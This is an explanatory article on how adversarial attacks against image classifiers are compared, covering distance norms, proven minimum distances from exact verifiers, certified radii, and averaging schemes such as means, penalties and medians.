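# Metrics for comparing adversarial attacks: average distance, proven optimality and success rate

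## What an attack returns and why attacks are compared

An adversarial attack is an algorithm that looks for a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning model err. Most research concerns image recognition, where the attack takes a picture that the model labels correctly and alters the pixels, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model mislabels it. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the output of GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, by shifting pixel values by the smallest step an eight-bit image can record.

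Researchers also use attacks to measure how robust a model is. If even a strong attack needs a large change to fool a model, the model is robust. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, partly because earlier papers had each shown a new attack beating older ones, but with different models, scores and amounts of computing. Researchers score attacks by the average size of the change, by how often that size is provably the smallest possible, or by how often the attack succeeds within a fixed limit. These scores can rank the same attacks differently.

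### Distance, and the smallest distance

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns one of a fixed set of labels. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, $x$ is a list of 784 pixel values between 0 and 1, and the labels are the ten digits. A neural network computes one score per label, called a logit, and returns the label with the highest logit. An attack adds a list of changes $\delta$ to the pixels, and the result $x+\delta$ must still be a valid image.

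The size of $\delta$ depends on the norm, the rule for turning a list of changes into one number. Four norms are in common use. Take an image of only four pixels and two possible changes to it:

| Norm | What it measures | Change (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | Change (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | number of altered pixels | 2 | 4 |
| $L_1$ | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| $L_2$ | ordinary straight-line distance | 0.5 | 0.4 |
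| $L_\infty$ | largest single change | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The left-hand change is smaller in $L_0$ and $L_1$ but larger in $L_2$ and $L_\infty$, so a distance can be interpreted only if the norm is stated. Counting conventions can also differ within the same norm. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) count a changed color pixel once in $L_0$, even if all three of its color channels changed. An earlier attack counted each changed channel, so one pixel could add up to 3 to the distance. Carlini and Wagner also acknowledge that no norm matches human perception perfectly.

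The adversarial distance is the size of the change an attack actually made. The minimum distance is the smallest one that exists for the input, whether or not any attack finds it:

$$d^*(x)=\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+\delta)\neq y,\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $n$ is the number of pixel values and $p$ specifies the norm. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) replaces $y$ with $f(x)$, the model's prediction on the original input. The two versions agree when that prediction is correct, but when it is wrong, the version with $y$ gives a minimum distance of zero because no perturbation is needed. For a classifier with 80% accuracy, a fifth of the inputs are then at distance zero, and including them lowers the average even though the attack is the same.

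The minimum has a formula for a linear classifier with two labels. The classifier computes $w\cdot x+b$ and picks the label by the sign, so the border between the labels is a flat plane. The $L_2$ minimum is the distance to that plane, $|w\cdot x+b|/\|w\|_2$, if the pixels stay in range. With weights (3, 4) and an output of 2, it is 2/5. The border in a neural network bends, and no such formula exists. Marro and Lombardi proved that even deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given limit is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which are built from sums, multiplications by constants and the function $\max(x,0)$. Nobody has a method for NP-complete problems that is fast in every case, but on small networks a solver can still prove the minimum. An attack that returns the minimum with a proof is called exact. All other attacks are heuristic, meaning they search without a guarantee.

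### A weak attack makes a model look strong

Suppose a heuristic attack returns an adversarial example at distance 4. That example is one of the candidates in the minimization above, so the minimum is at most 4. It could be 3.9 or 0.5, and we can't tell which from the attack's output. The distance from a heuristic attack is therefore an upper bound on the minimum. Carlini and Wagner describe the whole field this way, with attacks giving upper bounds on a model's robustness and proofs giving lower bounds.

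The error always goes in the same direction, so testing more inputs does not cancel it. A weak attack returns large distances or fails outright, as would a strong attack on a truly robust model. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Adversarial Frontiers* of the field's standard benchmark, where a good score may come from a good defense or a poor attack.

The mistake has been common. Defensive distillation, an early defense that trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built three stronger attacks, which found adversarial examples for every image they tried on the distilled networks. Four years later, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, re-tested more than 50 models from 35 papers.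 Under their combination of four attacks, all but two models had lower accuracy than their papers had reported, and 13 had accuracy more than 10% lower.

Weak attacks inflate some models' robustness more than others', so they can rank models in the wrong order. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) measured median $L_2$ distances on two defended MNIST networks. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 3.24 on the first network, which was trained on adversarial examples, and 2.78 on the second, which had a provable defense, so the first looked more robust. Their own new attack needed 1.15 and 1.62, which reverses the order. On a third network, trained on the small color pictures of the CIFAR-10 dataset, the two attacks nearly agreed, at 0.75 and 0.72, whereas on the first network Carlini and Wagner's distance was almost three times the new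 attack's. Even the 1.15 is only an upper bound on the true median distance.

A weak attack can also lead to wrong conclusions about training. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) continued to train a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples and measured its robustness with a weak attack and with their own stronger one. The measurements from the weak attack overstated the effect of the training and did not show a loss of robustness after the first extra pass through the data.

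Strong heuristic attacks also have this problem, to a lesser degree. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, found many inputs on a very small MNIST network for which the closest adversarial example was 30% or 40% nearer than the one a good iterative attack returned. The attack had stopped at a local minimum, a point that is better than those immediately around it but not the best overall.

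### What the search is for

Attacks differ in the problem they try to solve. A minimum-norm attack minimizes the distance, as in the formula above. A fixed-limit attack looks for the worst error it can cause within a perturbation limit $\varepsilon$ set by the user.

Fixed-limit attacks need a substitute for "worst error" because the model's label stays constant until it suddenly flips, which gives a search no direction to follow. They maximize a smooth loss instead, usually the cross-entropy, which is $-\ln$ of the probability the model gives to the correct label. But a higher loss does not always mean that an image is closer to causing an error. Suppose the model gives one altered image a probability of 0.40 for the correct label and 0.30 for each of two others. The loss is 0.92, and the model is still right. For another altered image, it gives the correct label 0.49 and a single other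 label 0.51. The loss is only 0.71, but the model is wrong. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy would choose the first image. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues more generally that an attack can solve its loss problem perfectly and still return no adversarial example.

The two kinds of attack also differ in what they return. A fixed-limit attack shows only whether it succeeded at one value of $\varepsilon$. A minimum-norm attack returns a distance, and *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) points out that these distances can be used afterwards to compute the model's accuracy at any limit. To get a distance from a fixed-limit attack, Cinà and colleagues run it repeatedly at different limits and keep the smallest at which it succeeds, which takes many more passes through the model.

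An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, such as making the model read a 7 as a 1. The untargeted minimum is the smallest of the targeted minima, so targeted distances tend to be larger. On the first of the MNIST networks above, the median for the attack of Brendel and colleagues rises from 1.15 to 1.70. Papers that report targeted results also have to say how they picked the target. Carlini and Wagner report results for the easiest wrong label, the hardest and a random one. Targeting can also help in an untargeted comparison, because a search for any error may start toward a label that takes a larger change to reach. Scionis and colleagues therefore add runs aimed at each of the nine likeliest wrong labels and accept any error those runs produce.

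### Seven common attacks

All seven attacks rely on the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which a small change to any one pixel would alter the loss or the logits.

The fast gradient method, from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step that moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss, $x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \text{loss})$. This is the most damaging change possible under an $L_\infty$ limit for a linear model with two labels, but a fast, crude approximation for a deep network.

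BIM, the basic iterative method, comes from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). It repeats the fast gradient step with a smaller step size and clips the result after each step so that the total change stays within the limit.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is so similar to BIM that Carlini, Katz and colleagues treat them as the same method. After each step, PGD moves the image back to the nearest point within the limit. The usual version, which researchers credit to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), starts from a random point inside the limit.

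Croce and Hein attribute many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size, so their version, APGD, adjusts the step size as it runs. It starts with large steps and halves the step size at set checkpoints if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving, it restarts from the best point found so far. The user chooses only the number of iterations.

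DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, is a minimum-norm attack. It treats the network as linear around the current image, uses the distance formula above to move to the nearest border of that linear model, and repeats until the label changes, usually within three rounds. It then stops without looking for a closer point.

The Carlini-Wagner attack minimizes the distance plus a constant $c$ times a penalty that stays positive until the wrong label has the highest logit. If $c$ is too small, the label doesn't change, and if $c$ is too large, the distance is larger than necessary, so the attack searches for the smallest $c$ that works. This search is slow. In tests of their design, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of $c$ with 10,000 steps for each.

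The Brendel-Bethge attack, which produced the 1.15 above, starts at an image that the model gets wrong, often far from the original. It finds the border between right and wrong answers and follows it toward the original, solving a small optimization problem at each step to pick the best direction.

### The table behind every score

Running several attacks on the same inputs produces a table with a row for each input and a column for each attack. Each cell holds a distance, or a failure if the attack returned no adversarial example at any distance. To fill each cell, Cinà and colleagues give the attack a query budget, which is a maximum number of forward and backward passes through the model, and record the distance of the closest adversarial example found at any point in the search. Many published implementations instead return the final image of the search, which may not be the closest.

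An attack's results in a comparison table depend on its code as much as on its underlying idea. In the $L_1$ comparison on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code ranked among the best attacks, while one software library's version ranked among the worst. The library used five random starts instead of one, and the extra starts used up the queries that the attack needed to try smaller limits.

Attacks also fail in practice. On some datasets, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues could not get the fast gradient method to fool a network on every image, even with a very large $\varepsilon$. Brendel and colleagues left some results blank because two older attacks had found too few adversarial examples to compute a median.

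Every score for an attack condenses its column of this table into one number, and papers differ in how they do it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) lists some papers that report success rates at a fixed limit and others that report median distances. Readers cannot convert one into the other without the table. Condensing also loses information about single inputs. In an example from *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), a model keeps 90% accuracy at a limit of 4/255, but this figure does not show how small a perturbation can fool the model on its most vulnerable inputs.

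In an invented example, ten inputs have minimum distances of 1 to 10, in arbitrary units. Attack A always returns 1.1 times the minimum. Attack B returns the minimum itself, except on inputs 3 and 5, where it returns 30. Attack C returns the minimum plus 0.5 on inputs 1 to 6 and fails on the rest.

| Input | Minimum distance | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.5 |
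| 2 | 2 | 2.2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.3 | 30 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.5 | 30 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 6.6 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 7.7 | 7 | failure |
| 8 | 8 | 8.8 | 8 | failure |
| 9 | 9 | 9.9 | 9 | failure |
| 10 | 10 | 11 | 10 | failure |

Attack A behaves like a search that stops slightly too early on every input. B finds the closest adversarial example on eight inputs but lands in a distant local minimum on the other two. C comes close on the easy inputs, beating A on input 6, but finds no adversarial example on the hard ones. With a real network, the second column would usually be missing, and B's distance of 30 on input 3 would look suspicious only because A and C had found adversarial examples more than eight times closer.

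## How the smallest possible distance is proved

To prove that 0.3 is the minimum distance for an image, someone has to find an adversarial example at 0.3 and show that the model labels every closer image correctly. Checking the example takes one run through the model, but nobody knows an equally quick way to check that no closer example exists.

### Why the problem is hard but finite

Marro and Lombardi proved their NP-completeness result by turning logic puzzles into networks. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and solving it means making each variable true or false so that every clause holds. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron $\max(C-A-B,\,0)$ outputs 1 if that clause fails and 0 if it holds. A network that starts from 1 and subtracts one such neuron per clause outputs 1 only at a solution, and a few more neurons can rule out inputs strictly between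 0 and 1. An attack that always found such a solution quickly would solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and therefore every other NP-complete problem. The result holds in $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$, for targeted and untargeted attacks.

It is a worst-case result, though. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verifiers, programs that prove or refute a stated property of a network. One set of test problems had 100 random 3-SAT puzzles written as ReLU networks, with up to 100 variables each. Four of the 13 competing tools solved them all.

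Exact answers are possible because a ReLU is either on and passes its input through, or off and outputs 0. Once we fix the state of every neuron, the network is a linear function, and finding the nearest error in $L_1$ or $L_\infty$ becomes a linear program, which computers solve fast. A network with $k$ ReLUs has at most $2^k$ patterns of on and off, so the number of linear programs is finite.

We can go through the whole list by hand for a network with one pixel $x$ and two hidden neurons:

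$$h_1=\max(x-0.4,\,0),\qquad h_2=\max(0.3-x,\,0),\qquad m=1-2h_1-10h_2$$

Here $m$ is the margin, the logit of the correct label minus the logit of the other label, and the model errs when $m$ is zero or less. The original pixel is 0.5, where $h_1$ is 0.1, $h_2$ is 0 and the margin is 0.8. Near this point, raising $x$ lowers the margin. A gradient attack therefore moves upward and finds its first error at 0.9, a distance of 0.4. The full list looks like this:

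| $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Pixel values | Margin | Nearest error | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | 0.4 to 1 | $1.8-2x$ | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| off | off | 0.3 to 0.4 | 1 | none | none |
| off | on | 0 to 0.3 | $10x-2$ | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| on | on | impossible | | | |

The minimum distance is 0.3, and it lies on the side that the gradient pointed away from.

Checking every pattern quickly becomes impractical as networks grow. The MNIST network on which Carlini and colleagues proved minimum distances had three hidden layers of 24 neurons each, which allows up to $2^{72}$ patterns. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about 150,000 years, so an exact attack has to rule out many patterns at once.

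### A binary search with yes-or-no questions

Carlini and colleagues used Reluplex, a verifier that extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to networks with ReLUs. Given an input and a distance $\delta$, Reluplex either proves that no adversarial example exists within $\delta$ or returns one. That is a yes-or-no answer, and they turned it into a minimum distance by binary search:

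1. Run a heuristic attack, in their case Carlini and Wagner's. Its distance is the upper end of the interval, and the lower end is 0.
2. Run Reluplex with a distance between the two ends.
3. If Reluplex returns an adversarial example, lower the upper end. If it proves that there is none, raise the lower end.
4. Repeat until the interval is narrower than 0.001, then report the upper end.

On the one-pixel network, the attack sets the upper end of the search interval at 0.4. Each step then checks whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance. The answer is no at 0.2, yes at 0.3 and no at 0.25. After nine checks, the interval around 0.3 is narrow enough.

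Each question takes a long time to answer, so starting with a good attack saves time. An interval that starts 0.06 wide needs six halvings, and one that starts 8 wide needs thirteen. The $L_1$ searches took longer than the $L_\infty$ searches partly because $L_1$ distances are much larger numbers. They also took longer because Reluplex could not express absolute values, so Carlini and colleagues rewrote them as $|v|=\max(2v,0)-v$, which adds one ReLU for each of the 784 pixels.

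Each combination of network and norm had 90 searches, covering ten images with nine target labels each. On the ordinary network, Reluplex finished 38 of the $L_\infty$ searches and only 6 of the $L_1$ searches. On an adversarially trained version of the same network, it finished 81 $L_\infty$ searches and 64 $L_1$ searches.

### One optimization problem with on/off variables

The search can also be a single optimization problem. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, wrote the network as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Take a ReLU with input $z$ and output $h$, and suppose we know that $z$ lies between a lower bound $l$ below zero and an upper bound $u$ above zero. The variable $a$ is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off:

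$$h\ge z,\qquad h\ge 0,\qquad h\le z-l(1-a),\qquad h\le u\,a,\qquad a\in\{0,1\}$$

If $a=1$, the third inequality becomes $h\le z$, which together with the first forces $h=z$. If $a=0$, the fourth becomes $h\le 0$, which together with the second forces $h=0$. In both cases the remaining inequalities allow everything a real ReLU could do and prevent a wrong choice of $a$. On the one-pixel network at $x=0.2$, the input to the second neuron is 0.1. Setting $a=0$ would require $h$ to be at most 0 and at least 0.1, so the solver has to set $a=1$.

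Expressing the distance requires no additional on/off variables. For $L_\infty$, the program has one variable $d$ that is at least as large as the size of every pixel's change, and the solver minimizes $d$. For $L_1$, each pixel has its own variable that is at least as large as the size of that pixel's change, and the solver minimizes the sum of these variables. Another constraint requires a wrong label to have the highest score.

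Solvers handle such programs by branch and bound. They first let each $a$ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. This relaxed program allows everything the real network can do and some things it can't, so its minimum is a lower bound on the true minimum distance. On the one-pixel network, the first lower bound is 0, which is useless. With pixel bounds of 0 and 1 and both on/off variables at one half, the inequalities permit $h_1=0.3$ and $h_2=0.15$ at the unchanged pixel. These values give a margin of −1.1 instead of the true 0.8, so the relaxed program counts the unchanged pixel as an error.

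The solver then splits the problem by whether the first neuron is on or off. If it is on, $x\ge 0.4$ and the input to the second neuron is at most −0.1, so the second neuron must be off, and the nearest error is at distance 0.4. If the first neuron is off, the solver splits again on the second and finds no error in one half and a nearest error at distance 0.3 in the other. On a large network, the solver also drops a branch as soon as the branch's lower bound exceeds the distance of the closest adversarial example found so far, so one linear program can rule out billions of patterns.

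How quickly this works depends on the bounds $l$ and $u$. If $u$ is zero or less, the neuron is always off, and if $l$ is zero or more, it is always on. Neither case needs an on/off variable. Tjeng and colleagues first compute rough bounds by interval arithmetic, which adds up the extremes of each input separately. They then use linear programs to compute tighter bounds only for neurons that the rough bounds leave undecided. On one MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, an average of only 121 stayed undecided when each pixel could change by up to 0.1, and deciding whether an adversarial example existed took an average of 3.5 seconds per input. Using the larger of $-l$ and $u$ as the size of both bounds, as earlier encodings had, raised that average to 4,598 seconds.

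The total number of neurons matters less. A second network with the same 4,804 ReLUs but different training had 546 open ones and took 136 seconds per input. A third had only 500 ReLUs, 298 of them open, and took 312 seconds. The mixed-integer program was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding targeted $L_\infty$ minima for MNIST images.

### What "proven" covers

Every proven optimum has a tolerance. Carlini and colleagues use 0.001, which is about a quarter of one gray level in an eight-bit image. They report the upper end of the search interval, so the true minimum can be up to 0.001 smaller. That is 2.5% of an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.04, but about 0.01% of an $L_1$ distance of 8. Counting how often an attack comes within, say, 1% of the optimum would need a finer search for that $L_\infty$ distance.

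The proof also holds only for the arithmetic that the solver assumes. Most verifiers treat the network as a function of exact real numbers, but computers round after almost every operation, both in the network and in the solver. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, exploited this rounding to attack networks checked with MIPVerify, the program of Tjeng and colleagues. They took images that MIPVerify had verified as robust and darkened each one until it could only just be verified. Then they looked for a nearly adversarial image within the limit and added random changes of about $10^{-7}$ per pixel, so that rounding might change the label. They tried this on 64 images with five ways of computing the same network, and in 82 of the 320 attempts they found an adversarial example where MIPVerify had ruled one out. A fast but less precise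 method of computing convolutions accounted for 32 of the 82.

Jia and Rinard chose these images to lie almost exactly where the verdict changes, so for an ordinary network the error in the minimum distance is probably far below 0.001. However, they warn that no safety margin is guaranteed to be enough. Proving robustness at 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, for example, might not be safe, because the error could be much larger on some networks.

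Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a network that uses rounding errors to fool a verifier. In 64-bit arithmetic, $10^{20}+2020-10^{20}$ gives 0 because the 2020 is lost in rounding, while $10^{20}-10^{20}+2020$ correctly gives 2020. Their network contains a sum of this kind, and its label depends on the order of the additions. They ran MIPVerify on it with three different solvers, over the entire range of valid inputs. Adversarial examples existed, but all three solvers returned that none did, under every setting tried. Because the huge weights would make the trick easy to detect, they also spread them over 20 or 50 layers, and the verifier still failed almost every time.

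Modeling the rounding exactly avoids the problem but takes a great deal of time and memory. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general-purpose program checkers on 912 tasks involving neural-network code. In its best configuration, ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, and ran out of time or memory on the other 750 tasks. CBMC, in the same configuration, gave 371 correct answers and 121 wrong ones.

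Ordinary bugs, as well as rounding errors, can make a verifier's answers wrong. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one such answer, and a newcomer with a bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples gave 955. These counts may be too low, since the organizers usually don't know the true answer and can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. The same check works in a comparison of attacks. If a heuristic attack finds a valid adversarial example whose distance is below the "proven" minimum by more than the tolerance, the proof is wrong.

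A solver can also wrongly accept an adversarial example that breaks a constraint by a rounding error. Earlier editions of the competition allowed a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that one tool could then prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 edition required the altered input to satisfy its limits exactly.

Time-outs are a bigger practical problem than rounding. A search that runs out of time proves only that the smallest distance lies between the largest distance the solver has ruled out and the distance of the closest adversarial example found so far. When Carlini and colleagues averaged over all 90 searches, they used the upper end of this interval for the unfinished ones. If Reluplex had not yet found a closer example than the attack had, the recorded "minimum" was the attack's own distance, so the attack appeared optimal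 on that input. Leaving out the unfinished searches has a different drawback, because the finished ones tend to be easier. In the 38 $L_\infty$ searches that finished on the ordinary network, the attack's distance was on average a third smaller than in all 90.

### Certified radius and proven optimum

A certified radius is a distance within which a verifier has proved that no adversarial example exists. It is a lower bound on the minimum distance, so the nearest adversarial example may lie just beyond it or several times as far away. A proven optimum, by contrast, comes with an adversarial example at the proven distance, up to the tolerance.

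Many verifiers produce only certified radii because they skip the branching. They compute a range that contains every output the network can produce, and often many that it can't. If the range contains no error, the input is safe. Otherwise the result is undecided.

Interval arithmetic on the one-pixel network shows how this loses distance. If the pixel can move by up to $r$ from 0.5, with $r$ above 0.2, then $h_1$ is at most $0.1+r$ and $h_2$ is at most $r-0.2$. The margin is therefore at least

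$$1-2(0.1+r)-10(r-0.2)=2.8-12r$$

This is positive as long as $r$ is below 0.233, so the certified radius is 0.233. That is smaller than the true minimum of 0.3 because the calculation sets both neurons to their maximum at once, which would require the pixel to be bright and dark at the same time.

A certified radius is a lower bound on the smallest possible distance, and the distance an attack finds is an upper bound. In the example, the certificate gives 0.233 and the gradient attack gives 0.4. Without an exact solver, we would know only that the attack's distance is at most 71% above the minimum, when it is actually 33% above.

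Brackets on trained networks are often wide. Tjeng and colleagues compared the certified radii from several methods with exact minima, averaged over 100 MNIST images. In $L_\infty$, the best certified radius was less than half the true minimum, even though the networks were small. The gap grew with depth. With a lower bound that loose, even if an attack found the exact minimum every time, we could prove only that its distances were no more than about 100% above the minimum.

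Upper and lower bounds can also bracket the fraction of inputs on which an attack can fool a model within a distance limit. On an MNIST network trained to withstand $L_\infty$ changes of up to 0.4, PGD fooled the model on 39.2% of test images. The best earlier certificates showed that no attack could succeed on more than 62.5%. The exact solver determined the result for every image and found that the true figure was 49.0%, so PGD had missed about one vulnerable image in five. It missed images much more often when their minimum distance was close to the limit.

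### What exact verifiers can handle in 2026

The tools in the 2026 competition answered yes-or-no questions, each with a time limit, usually between 20 seconds and 20 minutes. In the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94%. It combines branch and bound with fast bound calculations on graphics processors. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 and no recorded wrong answers. Its two developers built it over two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

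| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 300 neurons | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Fully connected image classifiers, 7 layers of 250 neurons | 0.6 or 1.1 million | 180 | 84% |
| Residual networks for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Residual network for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 89% |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

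The first attempts to settle the collision-avoidance questions took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now settle all of them with a limit of under two minutes per question. The 100% score for VGG-16 is less impressive than the network's size suggests, because there were only 18 questions and some allowed a change to just one pixel. The residual networks score lower partly because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed their questions, had removed the ones that a simple method could settle.

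The result for vision transformers needs more caution. These networks have only about 70,000 parameters, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The proposers had removed images for which a strong attack found an adversarial example, so a false proof would be hard to notice. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other problems.

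Six convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, trained to be easier to verify, provide a fairer test of everyday use. Their developer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. About 5% of all runs timed out, as did 14% of those on the worst network. The competition used 60 of these verification problems, chosen to include many hard ones, and the best tool solved 63% of them.

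All these figures concern a single limit, often a small one such as 1/255 or 2/255. Proving a minimum distance is harder because it requires testing several limits or solving one larger optimization problem, and larger distances leave more ReLUs that could be either active or inactive. A binary search also ends by testing limits very close to the minimum distance, where Jia and Rinard found that their solver often became extremely slow. The proven minima that researchers have used to score attacks therefore come from much smaller networks, such as the 72-neuron network of Carlini and colleagues and the small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks in Marro and Lombardi's UG100 dataset.

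## Average distance

The most common way to summarize an attack's distances is to average them. Methods of averaging differ in how they treat failures and in whether they use the minimum distances.

Let $d_i$ be the attack's distance on input $i$, $d_i^*$ the minimum distance and $n$ the number of inputs. The mean over successes adds up the distances that exist and divides by the number of successes. The penalized mean charges a fixed distance $P$ for each failure and divides by $n$. The median is the middle value after sorting, or the midpoint of the two middle values. The last two averages compare the attack with the proven minima:

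$$\text{ratio of means}=\frac{\sum_i d_i}{\sum_i d_i^*},\qquad \text{mean of ratios}=\frac1n\sum_i\frac{d_i}{d_i^*}$$

For the three invented attacks A, B and C, they give:

| Summary | True minima | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over successes | 5.5 | 6.05 | 10.7 | 4.0 |
| Mean, 10 per failure | 5.5 | 6.05 | 10.7 | 6.4 |
| Mean, 30 per failure | 5.5 | 6.05 | 10.7 | 14.4 |
| Median, failures infinite | 5.5 | 6.05 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
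| Ratio of means | 1 | 1.10 | 1.95 | 1.14 (six inputs) |
| Mean of ratios | 1 | 1.10 | 2.40 | 1.20 (six inputs) |

C has the lowest mean over successes, 4.0, which is below the true mean of 5.5. No attack can find a distance smaller than the minimum on any input, so C's mean is this low only because it excludes the four inputs on which C failed, which have the largest minimum distances.

### Failures and penalties

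Papers often average an attack's distance over only the images on which it succeeds. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), for example, compares attacks this way on correctly classified images. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) reports the same kind of mean next to the success rate, and its results show why the success rate is needed. On MNIST, with the hardest target label for each image and 100 steps per attack, the Carlini-Wagner attack had a mean $L_2$ distance of 2.61 and the paper's own attack, DDN, had 2.60. But DDN succeeded on every image, while the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on only 31.7%.

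More search can make this mean worse. Suppose C gets more time and also finds adversarial examples on inputs 7 to 10, again 0.5 above the minimum. Its earlier distances don't change, but its mean rises from 4.0 to 6.0 because the new successes are on hard inputs, which have large distances.

The MNIST results contain a similar jump, but harder images can't explain all of it. The attack had a 31.7% success rate when it spent all 100 steps on one value of the constant $c$. When it instead tried four values with 25 steps each, its success rate rose to 69.9% and its mean distance rose to 5.01. A much longer run succeeded on every image with a mean of 2.54, so much of the extra distance must have come from searches that stopped too early.

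One remedy is to average only over inputs on which every attack succeeded. On inputs 1 to 6, A has a mean of 3.85 and C has 4.0, so A is now ahead. Dolan and Moré, in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*, object that this biases a comparison against the most reliable solvers, since it excludes the problems that only they could solve. Here the restriction hurts B most, raising its mean to 12.2 by dropping its four exact results on inputs 7 to 10.

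Assigning a penalty $P$ to each failure keeps all the inputs in the average, but Dolan and Moré call the choice of penalty subjective. C's penalized mean is $2.4+0.4P$, so C is the best of the three attacks if $P$ is below about 9.1 and the worst if $P$ is above about 20.8.

Competitions have set the penalty for failed attacks in different ways. *Efficient Project Gradient Descent for Ensemble Adversarial Attack* (2019) describes a competition that counted every failure as a distance of 64, whatever the image. In *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018) counted each failure as the distance from the original image to a uniform gray one. For an MNIST digit, whose pixels are mostly close to black or white, this $L_2$ distance is about 14, roughly ten times what a good attack needs on an undefended network. If the distances were averaged with a mean, each additional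 1% of failures would raise the score by about 9%, so the score would mostly measure how often the attack fails. Brendel and colleagues avoided this by taking the median.

### The median

The median can be computed without choosing an exact penalty for failures, as long as a failure is assumed to be worse than the middle value. Counting failures as infinite distances gives medians of 6.05 for A, 7.5 for B and 6.0 for C. C still has the lowest median, even though it fails on four inputs in ten.

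The median does not depend on how large the values above the middle are. An attack that is exact on inputs 1 to 6 and fails on the other four has a median of 5.5, the same as the median of the true minima. B would also score 5.5 if its two bad results were on inputs 9 and 10 instead of 3 and 5. If both of those results had been 300 instead of 30, B's median would still be 7.5, but its mean would rise from 10.7 to 64.7. This is useful when a few outliers would otherwise decide a competition, but it makes the median reflect very little of an attack's performance on robust inputs.

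A lead like C's also appears in published results. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) compared its own attack, ALMA, with FMN, another minimum-norm attack. On one heavily defended MNIST network, FMN had a lower median $L_1$ distance than ALMA but also a lower success rate.

When an attack fails on more than half of the inputs, its median no longer measures distance. *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) records such medians as infinite. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* leaves them blank, as it does for the Carlini-Wagner attack, which succeeded on only 3% of images on the same defended network. *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attacks for Semantic Segmentation* (2022) counts each failure as an $L_\infty$ distance of 1, the largest change a pixel can undergo. The median then becomes 1, which a reader who doesn't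 know the convention could mistake for a measured distance.

*Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) argues that the median distance is the most suitable measure for attacks that start from an adversarial example and then shrink the change. Such attacks always have an adversarial example to return, however early they stop. Even so, the paper also reports the share of images on which the distance fell below a threshold.

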